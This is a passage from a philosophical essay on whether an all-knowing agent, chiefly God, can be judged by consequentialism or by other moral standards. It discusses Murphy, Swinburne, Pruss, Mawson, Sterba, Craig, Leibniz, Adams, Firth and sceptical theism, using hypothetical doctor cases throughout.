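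| Humean | They have psychological dispositions that do not come from reason. | God has no such dispositions. |
| Kantian | Each of them is only one person among others. | God is not one person among others. |
| Aristotelian | Their nature as human beings determines what it is for them to act well. | God does not belong to our kind. |

The remaining possibility is that rational creatures have a value of their own, which gives every rational agent a reason to promote their good. Murphy calls this contentious, and thinks it is especially implausible when the agent is God. Murphy does not see how the goodness of creatures could constrain what God does if all of it comes from God. He also expects an absolutely perfect being to have more discretion over the created world.

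Many consequentialists hold something close to the view that Murphy calls contentious, so they will want a stronger reason to give it up. The point about God as the source of goodness is stronger, but it isn't conclusive, because people who make promises create obligations that bind them. Murphy could reply that promises bind us only because of a general norm that we did not create, whereas nothing good exists independently of God.

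But a doctor who knew everything would still be a vulnerable human being and one person among others, and all four traditions would give her reasons to look after John. She also isn't the source of John's value. Murphy's argument therefore exempts, at most, a perfect creator.

Murphy limits the exemption by holding that God never intends evil, either as an end or as a means. To intend an evil is to make its occurrence part of what counts as success, and Murphy thinks this would be an unfitting response to God's own goodness. But Murphy follows Frances Kamm in distinguishing between intending an evil and making use of it, and he thinks God may make use of evils he does not intend. Someone who knows that he will die can buy life insurance for his heirs, which makes use of his death without intending it. In Murphy's view, God similarly made use of the early deaths of animals in natural selection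 to bring about rational creatures.

Suppose God could cure John without sacrificing any other good. On Murphy's view, God could reasonably cure him or leave him ill. Objective consequentialism implies that leaving him ill would be wrong, because a better outcome was available. But "it would be best for God to cure John" can mean that this is the correct choice for God to make, or only that the world would be better if he did. Murphy rejects the first claim but does not have to reject the second. So a consequentialist who uses "wrong" to mean "brings about less good than some alternative" can still call God's choice wrong. However, she would have to give up moral rationalism and accept that God might have no decisive reason to avoid acting wrongly. Murphy's argument therefore rules out judging God by consequentialist morality only if an act's wrongness must give the agent a decisive reason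 not to do it.

### Swinburne's best-acting God

Richard Swinburne (2022) argues in *God's Moral Goodness* that knowledge and power make God morally perfect. On his account, an all-knowing being knows which of its possible acts are good and which are better than others. Anyone who believes that an act is good has some motivation to do it, and more motivation to do an act they believe is better. People sometimes do the worse act because of nonrational inclinations they did not choose. An all-powerful being has no such inclinations, so it always does the best act, or one of the best if several are equally good. Sometimes there is no best act. If more stars are always better, for example, God could have improved on any number he created. In such cases he does some good act, and he never does a bad one. Swinburne calls such a being a "best-acting" God.

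Murphy concedes that if there were truths about what it would be morally best for God to do, God would know them and the argument would succeed. But Murphy doesn't think there are any, and being omniscient doesn't make there be any. God would then be best-acting only in a trivial sense, because there would be no best action he could fail to do. This doesn't help Swinburne, who wants to predict what kind of universe God would make.

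Swinburne argues that God has obligations to his creatures. A physician has a greater obligation to keep a patient alive when his life depends almost entirely on her not making a mistake than when her mistake would carry only a small risk of killing him. Human parents are a very small part of the cause of their children's existence, while God is the full cause of everyone's. He concludes that God's obligation to make our lives good is immensely greater than our obligation to our own children.

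Murphy replies that a being so different from us might have a higher morality of its own, instead of a larger share of ours. He also doubts that moral goodness belongs to God at all. Some perfections presuppose a limitation. A runner can be fast only because she occupies a limited space and has to move from one place to another. Power and knowledge do not presuppose such limitations, so we can attribute them to God literally. Murphy says that moral goodness, like speed, does presuppose a limitation, so we can attribute it to God only as a metaphor. On his view, God literally has perfect agency, which means that he acts perfectly on whatever reasons he has.

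*Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”* (Swinburne 2023) replies that God and human beings have the same general principles but apply them in different circumstances. An example from Murphy himself helps to show this. He has a reason to teach students at Georgetown University that other people do not have, but only because he agreed to teach them and everyone has a reason to keep their agreements. Swinburne thinks that God's greater power and responsibility likewise give him duties and rights that no parent has. He adds that promoting the well-being of rational creatures is part of what "morally good" means. But Murphy could accept this definition and still deny that God is morally good in that sense. Swinburne would still need to show that God has a reason to be morally good, which a definition cannot do.

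Swinburne and Murphy also disagree about what God intended. Swinburne argues that God must have intended the suffering involved in natural selection, because he could have made rational animals without it. His principle is that people intend an evil if they choose a means that involves it when they could have reached the same good without it. This seems too strong, since a driver who takes one of two equally good roads may know that it will make her car muddy without intending the mud. The principle is more plausible in Murphy's example of a man who crosses a room to get coffee and steps on someone's toes when he could easily have gone another way. Murphy says we suspect the man of doing it on purpose because he had a requiring reason to avoid the toes. God has no such reason to avoid harming animals, so we cannot draw the same inference about him. This defends Murphy's claim about God's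 intentions, but consequentialists will count the suffering whether or not God intended it.

Swinburne also finds it obvious that a perfect being would not let its creatures suffer for no good reason. Murphy answers that we should not trust such impressions much when they concern a being so far outside ordinary human life. Swinburne says that almost all believers and unbelievers share his reaction, so Murphy has the burden of justifying his view. The reaction has some weight, but it may come from assuming that God has requiring reasons like ours, which is the point in dispute.

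A different kind of objection is that if God might have made any sort of universe, the features of ours are not evidence that he made it. Murphy thinks a view of God can be true even if it rules out some arguments for God's existence. If God is immaterial, for instance, nobody can cite having touched him as evidence that he exists. But Murphy admits he does not know how to answer Climenhaga's stronger objection, that on Murphy's view nobody could be justified in being more than an agnostic. This is a serious problem for someone who believes in Murphy's God, but it does not show what reasons such a God would have if he existed.

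Swinburne's own argument does not apply to every all-knowing agent, because it rules out temptation by appealing to God's power. The second doctor might still give John drug C to inherit his house. Swinburne's God also lacks full foreknowledge, since he cannot be sure what people will freely choose, and he may sometimes regret the freedom he gave them.

### Every reason at once

Complete knowledge might give an agent more reasons to act on. Pruss (2011), in *Divine omnirationality, reward and punishment*, describes God as "omnirational", meaning that he acts for every reason that favours what he does, unless a higher-order reason excludes it. A person who knows that a donation will both save lives and reduce her tax bill may give only for the tax relief, but an omnirational being would act for both reasons.

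A request for something good is normally a reason to grant it. So if someone prays for a good thing and it happens, Pruss concludes that God brought it about partly because of the prayer and partly because it was good. Pruss's example of an excluded reason is a prayer someone makes after God has promised, as a punishment, not to hear that person's prayers for the next hour.

Lowe holds that reasons are features of an agent's situation, not states of the agent's mind. Someone who has not noticed a falling slate already has a reason to jump, but she cannot act on it until she sees the slate. An omniscient being would not miss any reasons. If God gives John drug B, he does it because it will relieve John's discomfort, because John's family will be glad, and for many other reasons that no human doctor could know. An omnirational God therefore acts on more reasons than anyone else, even if he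 does not need to search for them.

Pruss (2018) also argues that whenever God could have acted on a reason but did not, he had a reason for not doing so. Pruss's premises are that God is responsible for every contingent fact about his will, and that people are responsible only for what they do for reasons and for the results of those actions. That God did not act on a reason is a contingent fact about his will, so he must have had a reason for it.

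This seems to conflict with Murphy's view that God needs no reason to leave John ill. One could question the claim about responsibility, because a man may be responsible for forgetting his daughter's birthday even though he did not forget it for a reason. Pruss could answer that the man's responsibility comes from earlier choices, such as not writing the date down. But even if God always has a reason for not helping, it need not be a weighty one, and Murphy could still deny that God needs one.

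Omnirationality determines the reasons for which God acts, but not which act he chooses. In *Divine speech acts*, Pruss (2025) uses the idea in an account of God's intentions, on which God intends a result roughly when intending it would be a good reason for him to act. In other posts, Pruss allows that some values may be incommensurable, so that there is no fact about which of two acts is better on balance. An omnirational God would then have reasons for whatever he did, but might not always have a best act to do.

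Pruss has also worried that two reasons for the same act can be incompatible. Suppose Alice has a grudge against Bob and can do something that might help or harm him. She could do it hoping to take revenge, or hoping to benefit him, but it would make no sense to do it for both reasons. If two good motives could conflict in this way, God might be unable to act for every reason that favoured an act. Pruss conjectures that good motives never do. For example, someone in authority over Bob could do the same thing, content that the result would be either just punishment or mercy.

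Reasons against an act matter too. According to Pruss, if you do something that helps Alice and harms Bob, you should act despite the harm rather than ignore it. If you gave the harm no weight, Bob could complain even if helping Alice was justified. Pruss is not sure what taking the harm into account involves when the reasons for acting are conclusive, but he suggests that you may have to be someone who would have been open to refraining if they had not been conclusive. A being that never deliberates could meet this condition, so we could judge it by the concerns behind its acts as well as by their results.

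### A will that cannot go wrong

An agent could foresee its own wrongdoing, so the claim that its will cannot go wrong needs a separate argument. In *Freedom, human and divine*, Mawson (2005) tries to derive God's goodness from his knowledge and power.

Mawson assumes that only lack of power or knowledge can stop people from freely bringing about what they want. God lacks neither, so he is perfectly free. Perfect goodness means fulfilling every duty to others and doing the best thing for them whenever there is a best thing to do. To explain why people fall short of it, Mawson imagines a tutor who goes to the pub instead of teaching. If the tutor owes his students no more tutorials, he may just have limited time and want a drink. If he does owe them one, he may have forgotten it, be unable to control his craving, or selfishly decide that he will enjoy the pub more.

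God has unlimited time and resources, forgets nothing, and has no cravings he cannot control, so the only remaining reason he might do wrong is selfishness. Mawson argues that people want to do wrong only because it seems the best way to get something else. An all-powerful being can always get what it wants without doing wrong, and an all-knowing being knows this, so God could never want to do wrong.

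But some aims can only be achieved by doing wrong. If someone wants John to die in terror because of an old grudge, she cannot achieve this innocently, however powerful she is. Mawson could say that a perfectly rational being would not have such a desire, but then his argument would depend on what it is rational to want, as well as on knowledge and power. He also assumes that God always has a reason to do what perfect goodness demands. Murphy would deny this if perfect goodness means doing the best for creatures.

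Wes Morriston argues that theists face a dilemma over whether the ability to choose evil is a power or a weakness. If it is a power, an all-powerful God must have it, so his goodness is not guaranteed. If it is a weakness, human beings would be better off without it, yet many theists explain the evil in the world by appealing to the value of our moral freedom. Mawson replies that the same ability can be a power for one being and a liability for another. Seneca tells of a captured Spartan boy who killed himself by running into a wall to avoid slavery. The ability to kill himself gave the boy some power over his situation, but it would have been only a liability if he could have overpowered his captors and escaped. Similarly, the ability to do less than the best can be useful to people with limited time and knowledge, but God could use it only to act unreasonably.

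Morriston answered that the ability to choose evil might still be a power, in which case the best possible being would not be all-powerful. Mawson thinks we cannot decide what counts as a power without making value judgements. A cook who can ruin dinner by accident has an ability that other cooks lack, but this doesn't make him more powerful. If Mawson is right, a being that cannot do wrong is still free, and its acts are just as much its own.

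Kant discussed such beings in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:414), where he called a will that necessarily agrees with the moral law a holy will. He held that "ought" is out of place for it, and that imperatives are for beings like us, who may fail to do what is good. But he also wrote that a perfectly good will would be subject to objective laws of the good just as much as ours is. These laws would not constrain it, because it has no tendency to depart from them.

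William Alston argued similarly that God has no obligations, because someone can have an obligation only if they could fail to fulfil it, and God is good by nature. Alston was defending the theory that our moral obligations consist in God's commands, which seems to make God's own goodness consist in obeying himself. If God has no obligations, his goodness can instead consist in being loving, just and merciful.

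For both Kant and Alston, then, God can be good without being subject to commands. A perfect speller doesn't need to be told to spell "rhythm" correctly, but her spelling of it is still correct. Objective consequentialism can likewise rank the acts of a being that nobody needs to command. If "right" implies an obligation, Alston's argument means that consequentialists should not call God's acts right, but they could still say that no alternative would have been better.

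Murphy also separates obligations from goodness. He thinks one could plausibly hold that God has no obligations but must do what is best. But he finds it implausible that God must do what is best for creatures without having requiring reasons to promote their good. Kant's and Alston's arguments do not show that God lacks such reasons, so they do not help settle Murphy's disagreement with Swinburne.

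According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness*, perfect goodness includes having the best desires and character traits and acting in a way that nothing could surpass. We can call a will with these qualities infallibly good only if there is some standard by which it would go wrong if it acted differently. Anyone who exempts the agent from consequentialism because its will is perfect must therefore accept some standard for its acts, though that standard need not be consequentialist.

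## Which other standards could apply

Philosophers of religion have proposed several standards for an agent who knows everything, mostly in debates about whether a good God could permit the suffering in the world. The simplest is the standard we apply to one another, without the excuses it allows.

### Blame without excuses

Dore (1972), in *Ethical Supernaturalism and the Problem of Evil*, sets out and then criticises an argument of this kind, which he calls "the atheist's argument". According to the argument, some people are morally reprehensible because they fail to abolish suffering that destroys the sufferer's character. An all-powerful and all-knowing being also fails to abolish it, so this being is reprehensible too, unless it differs in some relevant way, such as being unable to end the suffering or not knowing its effects. But an all-powerful and all-knowing being can end the suffering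 and knows its effects.

Full knowledge makes this standard stricter because it rules out honest error as an excuse, as Mawson notes in *The problem of evil and moral indifference*. However, an excuse is only one way to answer a charge of wrongdoing.

| Answer | Example | Can an agent with full knowledge use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse: the act was wrong, but the agent is not to blame | Jill gives John the fatal drug because a laboratory mislabelled it | Not if the excuse is ignorance |
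| Justification: the act was not wrong, all things considered | The doctor withholds B from John because another patient will die without it | Yes |
| Exemption: the standard does not cover this agent | A two-year-old pours the only bottle of B down the sink | Only if the exemption does not depend on a lack of understanding |

Anyone who offers an excuse accepts that the standard applies to them. The argument's strongest conclusion requires the agent to be exempt from the standard, but full knowledge only removes excuses. The toddler is exempt because she understands too little, and that reason doesn't apply to an agent who understands everything.

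Dore's own replies to the problem of evil are justifications. He defended a soul-making theodicy, on which suffering is worth permitting because people can show virtues such as courage and compassion only in response to it. This seems to imply that we should often leave people to suffer. Internet Infidels' *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* (2022) gives an example in which someone's suffering has a value of −10 and the courage it evokes has a value of 15. Together they are worth 5, so relieving the suffering is an improvement only if the act of relief is worth more than 5. A year of courage is presumably worth more than ten minutes of it, so if the suffering would last long enough, no act of relief could make up for ending it.

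In 1970 Dore responded that human beings have duties to relieve suffering, and not to cause it, even when this lowers the total value. He argued that God has no such duties, because his power is so great that obeying them would enormously reduce the total, whereas we can hardly affect it. The Internet Infidels essay answers with the example of a biologist who could release a gas that would cause genetic malformations in every future generation. Her power to affect so many people seems to make her duty not to release it stricter.

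Dore's second reply, from 1974, appeals to knowledge instead of power. A believer has only faith that the good served by suffering outweighs it, and faith alone cannot justify an act that seems immoral. God knows that the good outweighs the suffering, so he may cause suffering where we may not. Internet Infidels objects that this gives nobody a reason to think the good does outweigh the suffering. That is a fair criticism of the reply as a theodicy, but the reply still shows how a single standard can permit one agent to do what it forbids to another who knows less. For example, the second doctor may give John drug B, but Jill may not give it to him on a hunch.

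### Doing evil for the sake of good

Another possible standard is the Pauline principle, named after St Paul, that one should never do evil so that good may come of it. James Sterba relies on it in his book *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), though he allows exceptions, for instance when the evil is trivial. An article in Skeptic describes a minimal part of the principle that is supposed to have no exceptions, which is that you should keep a small child from going hungry, or help the victim of a brutal assault, if you can do so easily and without violating anyone's rights. The article claims that consequentialists would accept this too, since they could have no good reason to violate it. This is plausible for people, who never know that a child's hunger will lead to some great good. But a consequentialist with full knowledge might know this, and would then have a reason to let the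 child go hungry.

The principle doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance. Suppose the second doctor knows that killing John with drug C would let her save five other patients with his organs. The principle still forbids killing him. It assesses how the agent pursues a good outcome, so the better outcome doesn't always decide what is right.

According to *Evil and Divine Power* (2021), Sterba thinks the principle underlies the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a good enough reason can make it permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means. This distinction between intended and foreseen harm might seem to disappear for an agent who foresees everything. Henry Sidgwick recommended counting every foreseen consequence as intended, at least in exact moral discussion.

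But people are sometimes certain of a harm too, and the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it still holds. A dentist knows that drilling a tooth will hurt, and so does a torturer who drills one to make a prisoner talk. The dentist's treatment would still succeed if the patient felt nothing, but a prisoner who felt nothing would have no reason to talk. By Murphy's test of what counts as success, only the torturer intends the pain.

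An agent with full knowledge may need the distinction between intended and foreseen harm more than we do. If driving to work changes who is born, almost everything the agent does will eventually lead to somebody's death. A rule against causing any foreseen harm would leave it no permissible action, while a rule against intending harm would not. The distinction does not excuse every side effect, though. The dentist is justified in hurting her patient because she has no better way to save the tooth. An all-powerful agent would have a better way, so its power makes foreseen harms harder to justify, even though its knowledge does not make them intended.

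Sterba applies the Pauline Principle to what God permits as well as to what God does. In *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?*, Flannagan (2022) argues that this requires the premise that God may not do anything human agents are always forbidden to do. In a passage Flannagan quotes, Sterba imagines parents who let someone brutally assault their children so that the children can grow morally by forgiving the attacker. We would hardly think the parents justified, and Sterba expects us to judge God the same way.

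Flannagan replies that a theist can reject the premise by adopting a divine command theory, on which our duties come from God's commands. The Pauline principle would then bind us because God has commanded us to follow it, but it would not bind God. This exemption comes from God's role as the source of duties, so a doctor who knew as much as God would still have to follow the principle. Flannagan claims only that a theist can consistently take this view, which is enough to answer the charge that God and evil are logically incompatible. But the argument gives people who reject divine command theories no reason to exempt God.

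*In Answer to the Pauline Principle* argues, without appealing to any exemption, that the victims of terrible evils might reasonably consent to their suffering. Full knowledge could help here, because a surgeon has to guess what an unconscious patient would agree to, while an agent with conditional knowledge would know, if there is a truth about it. But this may not be enough, since a patient who refuses an operation and is later glad that the surgeon ignored him was still operated on against his will.

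Bishop (2021), in *On the Significance of Assumptions about Divine Goodness and Divine Ontology*, mentions the reverse of premise 1, the possibility that limits like Sterba's apply to human beings and consequentialism applies to God. People might need firm prohibitions to guide them, while only the creator may act on outcomes alone. Bishop doubts this, because the Abrahamic religions describe a God who cares about each creature as well as about the overall result. He cites Marilyn Adams, who holds that God must be good to every person he creates. On her view, God must do more than make someone's horrendous suffering serve a greater good. He must also bring that person, and even the people who caused the suffering, into a joyful and everlasting relationship with him.

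Her standard assesses how God treats each individual over that person's whole existence. Foreknowledge does not make the standard easier to meet, since a God who knew that one person's misery would benefit millions would still owe that person something. But the standard requires life after death. Bishop and Ken Perszyk also doubt that someone who first lets you suffer horrors and then befriends you can have the best kind of relationship with you. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to make humanity happy if doing so required torturing one child to death, and his brother says no. Bishop thinks reasonable people may disagree about such questions permanently. If they do, an argument against God that depends on answering no will succeed only for those who share that answer.

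### Outcomes that matter but do not decide everything

The blogger Jonathan Pearce argues that theodicies make God a consequentialist. God would have known that the tsunami of 2004 was going to kill about 280,000 people, and he could have stopped it. If he is perfectly good, he must have permitted it for the sake of some greater good, so the results are what justify him. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig answers Pearce in a recorded conversation, Reasonable Faith's *Is God a Consequentialist?*

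Craig gives the example of a medic who arrives after a terrorist attack and finds people bleeding to death. She passes over some people she could help and goes to those with the best chance of surviving. She considers consequences to work out what loving her neighbour requires, but that duty does not come from its consequences. Craig adds that the rape and murder of a little girl would still be wrong even if it happened to have wonderful results.

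In *Is God a Consequentialist?*, Craig (2013) quotes Steve Wykstra's point that God may permit an evil only if it serves some greater good, but it does not follow that he permits every evil that does. Craig gives the crucifixion of Jesus as an example. God could permit people to crucify Jesus because of the good that would come of it, but he could not cause them to do it by overriding their free will.

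This answers Pearce's inference, because almost every moral theory gives some weight to consequences. The triage example is weaker. The medic has to leave some people to die because she cannot treat everyone at once, but an all-powerful God could. Craig therefore has to appeal to goods that even God cannot have without permitting suffering, such as free choice. The example also doesn't distinguish his view from consequentialism, since a consequentialist medic would treat the same patients.

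To separate the two views, Craig needs a case in which permitting or causing an evil would have better results and God would still refuse. The murder of the girl shows that the views can differ about human acts. But God permitted the murder, and on Craig's account the good results may be part of what justified him. The forced crucifixion is closer to what Craig needs, although a consequentialist could reply that overriding free will is bad enough to make the outcome worse. Craig shows that a theodicy need not be consequentialist, but he says little about the other conditions, so it's hard to say what God could do that would fail to meet them.

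This mixed standard still applies to an agent with full knowledge. Even if the murderer had foreseen all the wonderful results, Craig would presumably still say that the murder was wrong.

Pearce and Craig also disagree about Noah's flood. Pearce thinks that killing nearly everyone could be justified only by its results, such as deterring others. Craig says the flood was retribution, which is good in itself because the guilty deserve it. But a consequentialist can count anything good in itself as a good outcome, so the appeal to desert departs from consequentialism only if desert also limits whom God may harm. The animals that drowned had done nothing to deserve it. Craig answers that they belonged to God, who had a right to kill them, which is an appeal to ownership rather than to outcomes or desert.

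Craig's other reply exempts God, as Flannagan's does. Craig says that God does not command himself and so has no duties for consequentialism to determine. Like Alston, he still expects God's acts to fit a loving and just nature.

### Rules for people who make mistakes

An all-knowing agent might also make rules for others. William Hunt (2022), in *Is God a Rule-Consequentialist?*, considers which morality God would want people to follow. (He is not the Hunt who writes on foreknowledge.) Rule-consequentialists judge acts by whether they follow rules, and judge the rules by how well things go when a society accepts them. William Hunt hypothesizes that God knows rule-consequentialism is the best moral practice for fallible people with free will.

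His evidence is that eight rules, including "do not murder", "help others in distress" and "foster freedom", appear in some form in the scriptures of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. He gives the hypothesis an initial probability of 0.5, assuming that God exists, and estimates that such scriptures are twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67.

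The estimate of "twice as likely" is doubtful, because we would expect the same rules if God thought people had a duty to follow them whatever the consequences. William Hunt replies that a perfectly loving God would not want people to keep a rule when this did more harm than breaking it, and that several of the rules set positive aims rather than prohibitions. He also points out that in scripture God breaks the rules for a greater good, as when he drowns the Egyptians in the Red Sea. But this is evidence about how God acts, not about which morality he gives to people. If anything, it suggests that God judges his own acts directly by their outcomes.

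A second calculation, which does not assume that God exists, raises a theist's confidence in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.56, an agnostic's from 0.3 to 0.37 and an atheist's from 0.1 to 0.19. William Hunt counts all three increases as confirmation. This seems to be a mistake, because his formula averages over whether or not the scriptures contain such rules, and so never uses the information that they do. The increases show only that the starting figures were inconsistent with his other estimates.

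However, the idea does not depend on these numbers. Hare's archangel could likewise choose principles for people who lack its knowledge. We can assess an all-knowing lawgiver by the rules it chooses, and its knowledge only makes it better at choosing them.

Rules of this kind are little help in judging the lawgiver's other acts. Suppose the best rule for doctors is never to prescribe an untested drug when a tested one is available. If B is untested, the second doctor must give John drug A, although she knows that B would cure him. We could make an exception for doctors who know everything, but then her rule would be "do whatever is best", which is ordinary consequentialism.

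### Choosing a whole world

If God created everything, he chose a whole world, not only rules. Leibniz argued in his *Theodicy* (1710) that a perfectly wise and good God, who knows every possible world, must have chosen the best one. An evil in our world is then no objection to God if every world without it would have been worse overall. This standard requires full knowledge, since nobody could be expected to choose the best world without knowing the others. But it doesn't let us judge God's acts one at a time. To condemn him for letting John die, we would have to compare the entire history of this world with the histories of other possible worlds.

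In 1972, Robert Adams denied that God must create the best world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* explains that he imagined a less excellent world whose creatures would not exist in the best one. None of them has a life so miserable that it would have been better never to have existed, and each is at least as happy as it would be in any other world where it could exist.

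Adams argues that God would not wrong anyone by creating this world, because its creatures could not have been better off and the creatures of the best world would never exist to be wronged. He also argues that the choice would not show a defect in God's character, because God might love creatures regardless of their merit, a disposition Adams calls grace. He compares God to a man who breeds goldfish even though he could have bred more excellent animals, such as cats or dogs.

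Erik Wielenberg replies to Adams that a virtuous agent also pursues valuable things in proportion to their value, which God would fail to do by creating a lesser world. William Rowe grants that God might violate no obligation by choosing a lesser world, but says that a being who chose a better one would be better than God. Consequentialists will object to Adams's whole approach, because they think one outcome can be worse than another even if it isn't worse for anybody. Adams judges what God may do by what God owes to particular creatures, not by which outcome is better. His argument applies even if God knows exactly how much better the other world would be.

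Leibniz's standard may also become trivial. If God exists necessarily and his goodness compels him to create the best world, then he could not have created any other, and the lesser worlds would not really be possible. Ours would be the best only because it was the only possible world, and a consequentialist would have no alternatives with which to compare God's choice.

There may be no best world, just as there is no best number of stars in Swinburne's example. Objective consequentialism then implies that God acts wrongly whichever world he creates, because he could have created a better one. Rowe and others have used a similar idea to argue that there is no perfect God, since if God could have made a better world, he could have acted better and so could have been better. Leibniz thought that if there had been no best world, God would not have created any.

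Bruce Langtry replies that, under a correct moral theory, an agent in this position should satisfice, or choose something good enough. Otherwise the theory would rule out every option. For Langtry, a world is good enough only if it is far better than those that barely avoid being disappointing. This seems right, because the difficulty comes from having unlimited options. Someone who could give a charity any sum she named, however large, would face the same difficulty whether or not she knew the future. A consequentialist can accept satisficing here without letting the second doctor settle for drug A, because John's case has a best option.

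Several worlds might also be unsurpassed, either because they are exactly equal or because they can't be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Mann's example of Teresa, who can either care for the dying poor in Calcutta or have a successful career in opera. Neither life seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would not make the operatic life the better one. If two worlds are related this way and no world is better than either, objective consequentialism allows God to create whichever he likes.

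Mawson argues that in such cases we can judge an agent only for keeping to the permissible options. He discusses Sartre's story of a young Frenchman torn between fighting for his country and staying with his sick mother. If the moral reasons are exactly balanced, the young man deserves no more praise for one choice than for the other, but he would still be wrong to run away to Switzerland.

For a consequentialist, an omniscient agent will rarely face a morally indifferent choice. A guest at a party can treat the choice between a Martini and an orange juice as morally indifferent because she cannot trace its effects. If she knew them all, she would almost certainly find that one drink led to a better future than the other.

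Mawson argues that God's choice to create our universe may have been morally indifferent. He assumes that determinism is true and that certain forms of consequentialism are false. On his view, someone is blameworthy for an act only if it leaves somebody worse off than an alternative would have. Even a tiny change in the laws of nature or the initial state of the universe would probably have prevented stars and planets from forming, and none of us would have existed. So no other deterministic universe would have been better or worse for us. He concludes that the suffering in our universe is not evidence about God's moral character.

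An obvious reply is that God could have kept the same beginning and intervened later. Mawson answers that constant miracles would be incompatible with determinism, but he allows that a few might not be. He admits that he still has to show why God is not obliged to perform more of them than God seems to, and says that he lacks the space. This is a large gap, because a miracle that stopped the tsunami would have left the same people on the same beaches, much better off. Mawson's condition for blame also has the unwelcome result that a God who deliberately created a world of unrelieved misery, when he could have created a happy world with different inhabitants, would not be blameworthy. Adams avoids this by requiring that no creature's life be worse than never existing.

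### The fully informed observer

Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as by approving of it. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experiences. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth excluded ethical facts from its knowledge because defining rightness by the reactions of a being that already knows what is right would be circular.

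Firth's theory applies to anybody's acts, even those of an agent who knows everything, because the observer knows just as much. Suppose the second doctor gives John drug C to inherit his house. She knows as much about the drugs as the observer, but she isn't disinterested, and the observer would presumably disapprove. But the theory doesn't give a definite account of which acts are right, since the observer might approve only of the best outcomes or might also care about promises and desert.

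One standard objection resembles a question Plato raised about the gods. If the observer approves of acts because they are right, something else must make them right. If its approval makes them right, it seems cruelty would be right if the observer happened to approve of it. Firth's defenders can say that the observer's approval is not arbitrary, since it responds to the facts, but they then have to explain why those facts do not make the act right by themselves.

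Ideal observers also might not all agree. Two of them might know the same facts and be equally impartial, yet one might care more about loyalty and the other about preventing pain. If one disapproved of a betrayal that relieved suffering and the other approved, the theory would give no verdict, because it requires all ideal observers to react the same way.

A separate worry is that theories tying moral truth to someone's state of mind cannot explain real disagreement. If "right" meant "I approve of it", two people arguing about an act would only be describing themselves. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem. On his view, the two people are making conflicting claims about how the same kind of observer would react.

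Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, objects to Firth's requirement that the ideal observer be dispassionate. She argues that the observer should have passions because they motivate action and make moral decisions attainable for humans. A being that knew how someone would die but felt nothing about it might not react at all. But strong feelings could make observers partial and lead them to disagree more often.

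Baker's argument against a perfectly rational omniscient agent is less of a threat to Firth's theory than to Michael Smith's, because Firth's observer only has to react to acts, not deliberate about its own. But this makes the theory harder to apply to God. If God is the ideal observer, he will presumably approve of whatever he does, so his approval is not much of a test. We would have to ask how a different observer would react, one that knew everything God knows but had no stake in defending his acts.

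## How evaluators can judge an agent who knows far more than they do

An agent can know far more than the people who judge it without knowing everything. Some believers hold that even God cannot foreknow what people will freely do. Maitzen (2017), in *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*, points out that such a God could still have beliefs about the future so well justified that it would be immoral not to act on them. An agent like this has to work with probabilities, as Jill does, so premise 1 gives no reason to exempt it from consequentialism. The agent can still use the theory as a guide, but its evaluators cannot apply it to the agent's acts without knowing much of what the agent knows.

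### A gamble or a good prescription

Suppose Jill has used the 99 per cent accurate test, and it indicated B. Its accuracy is just above the 0.982 threshold, so on her evidence she ought to give B. A medical student watching her knows what the three drugs can do but has not heard about the test. He calculates an average of −450 for B, so she seems to him to be risking a patient's life to clear up a rash.

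The student and Jill agree about the values and the formula. If what she ought to do depends on her evidence, his figure of −450 does not show that she acted wrongly, and he has to estimate how likely it is that she knew something he did not. Under objective consequentialism, he would instead have to know which drug would cure John, and he does not know that either.

Waiting to see whether John recovers helps the student less than one might expect. If John recovers, the student learns that B was the cure, so Jill's act was right on the objective view. But a doctor who guessed would also pick the cure half the time. Suppose the student initially thought Jill was equally likely to have run the test or guessed. John's recovery would raise the probability that she ran it from 0.5 to only 0.66. His death would lower it to 0.02, even though one in every hundred patients treated on the basis of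 the test dies.

Jill can settle the matter by showing the student the laboratory report. Such questions are harder to settle when the evaluator could not have found the agent's reasons, or could not follow an explanation of them. Philosophers of religion have studied this problem closely, because many believers say that God has such reasons for permitting evil.

### From "we see no reason" to "there is none"

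In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Nobody can think of a good that depends on its suffering, and Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003), set out an argument of this type. In outline, it goes:

1. We have found no reason why the world would not be better if a perfect being had prevented this evil.
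2. So there is no such reason.
3. There is some reason to think the world would be better, because the evil is so awful.
4. So, all things considered, the world would be better if a perfect being had prevented it.
5. A perfect being would then have prevented it, so there is no perfect being.

They add that the improvement must not be arbitrary, as it might be if there were no best world.

Sceptical theists hold that our failure to see a good reason for God to permit some evil is little or no evidence that there is none, so they reject the step from line 1 to line 2. Stephen Wykstra argued in 1984 that not finding a reason is evidence that none exists only if we would have been able to find one had it existed. Someone who sees no elephant in Jill's surgery can conclude that there isn't one, but he can't conclude that there are no bacteria just because he sees none. Wykstra thought God's reasons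 were like the bacteria, because we could not even understand them.

Michael Bergmann gave the view a more general basis in 2001. He claimed that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of the goods there are, and said the same about evils and the ways in which a good can depend on permitting an evil. Perry Hendricks has since argued for a similar scepticism. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (Simek 2025) summarises his view: for any event, we have no good reason to rule out a connection with something beyond our grasp, so we cannot assume that the connected goods and evils we know about are typical.

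This resembles Lenman's point about invisible consequences, but Bergmann's scepticism covers values as well as future events. The student already knows that a cure is good, so he would understand Jill's reason at once. Bergmann's God, however, might be acting for a good that no human has ever thought of.

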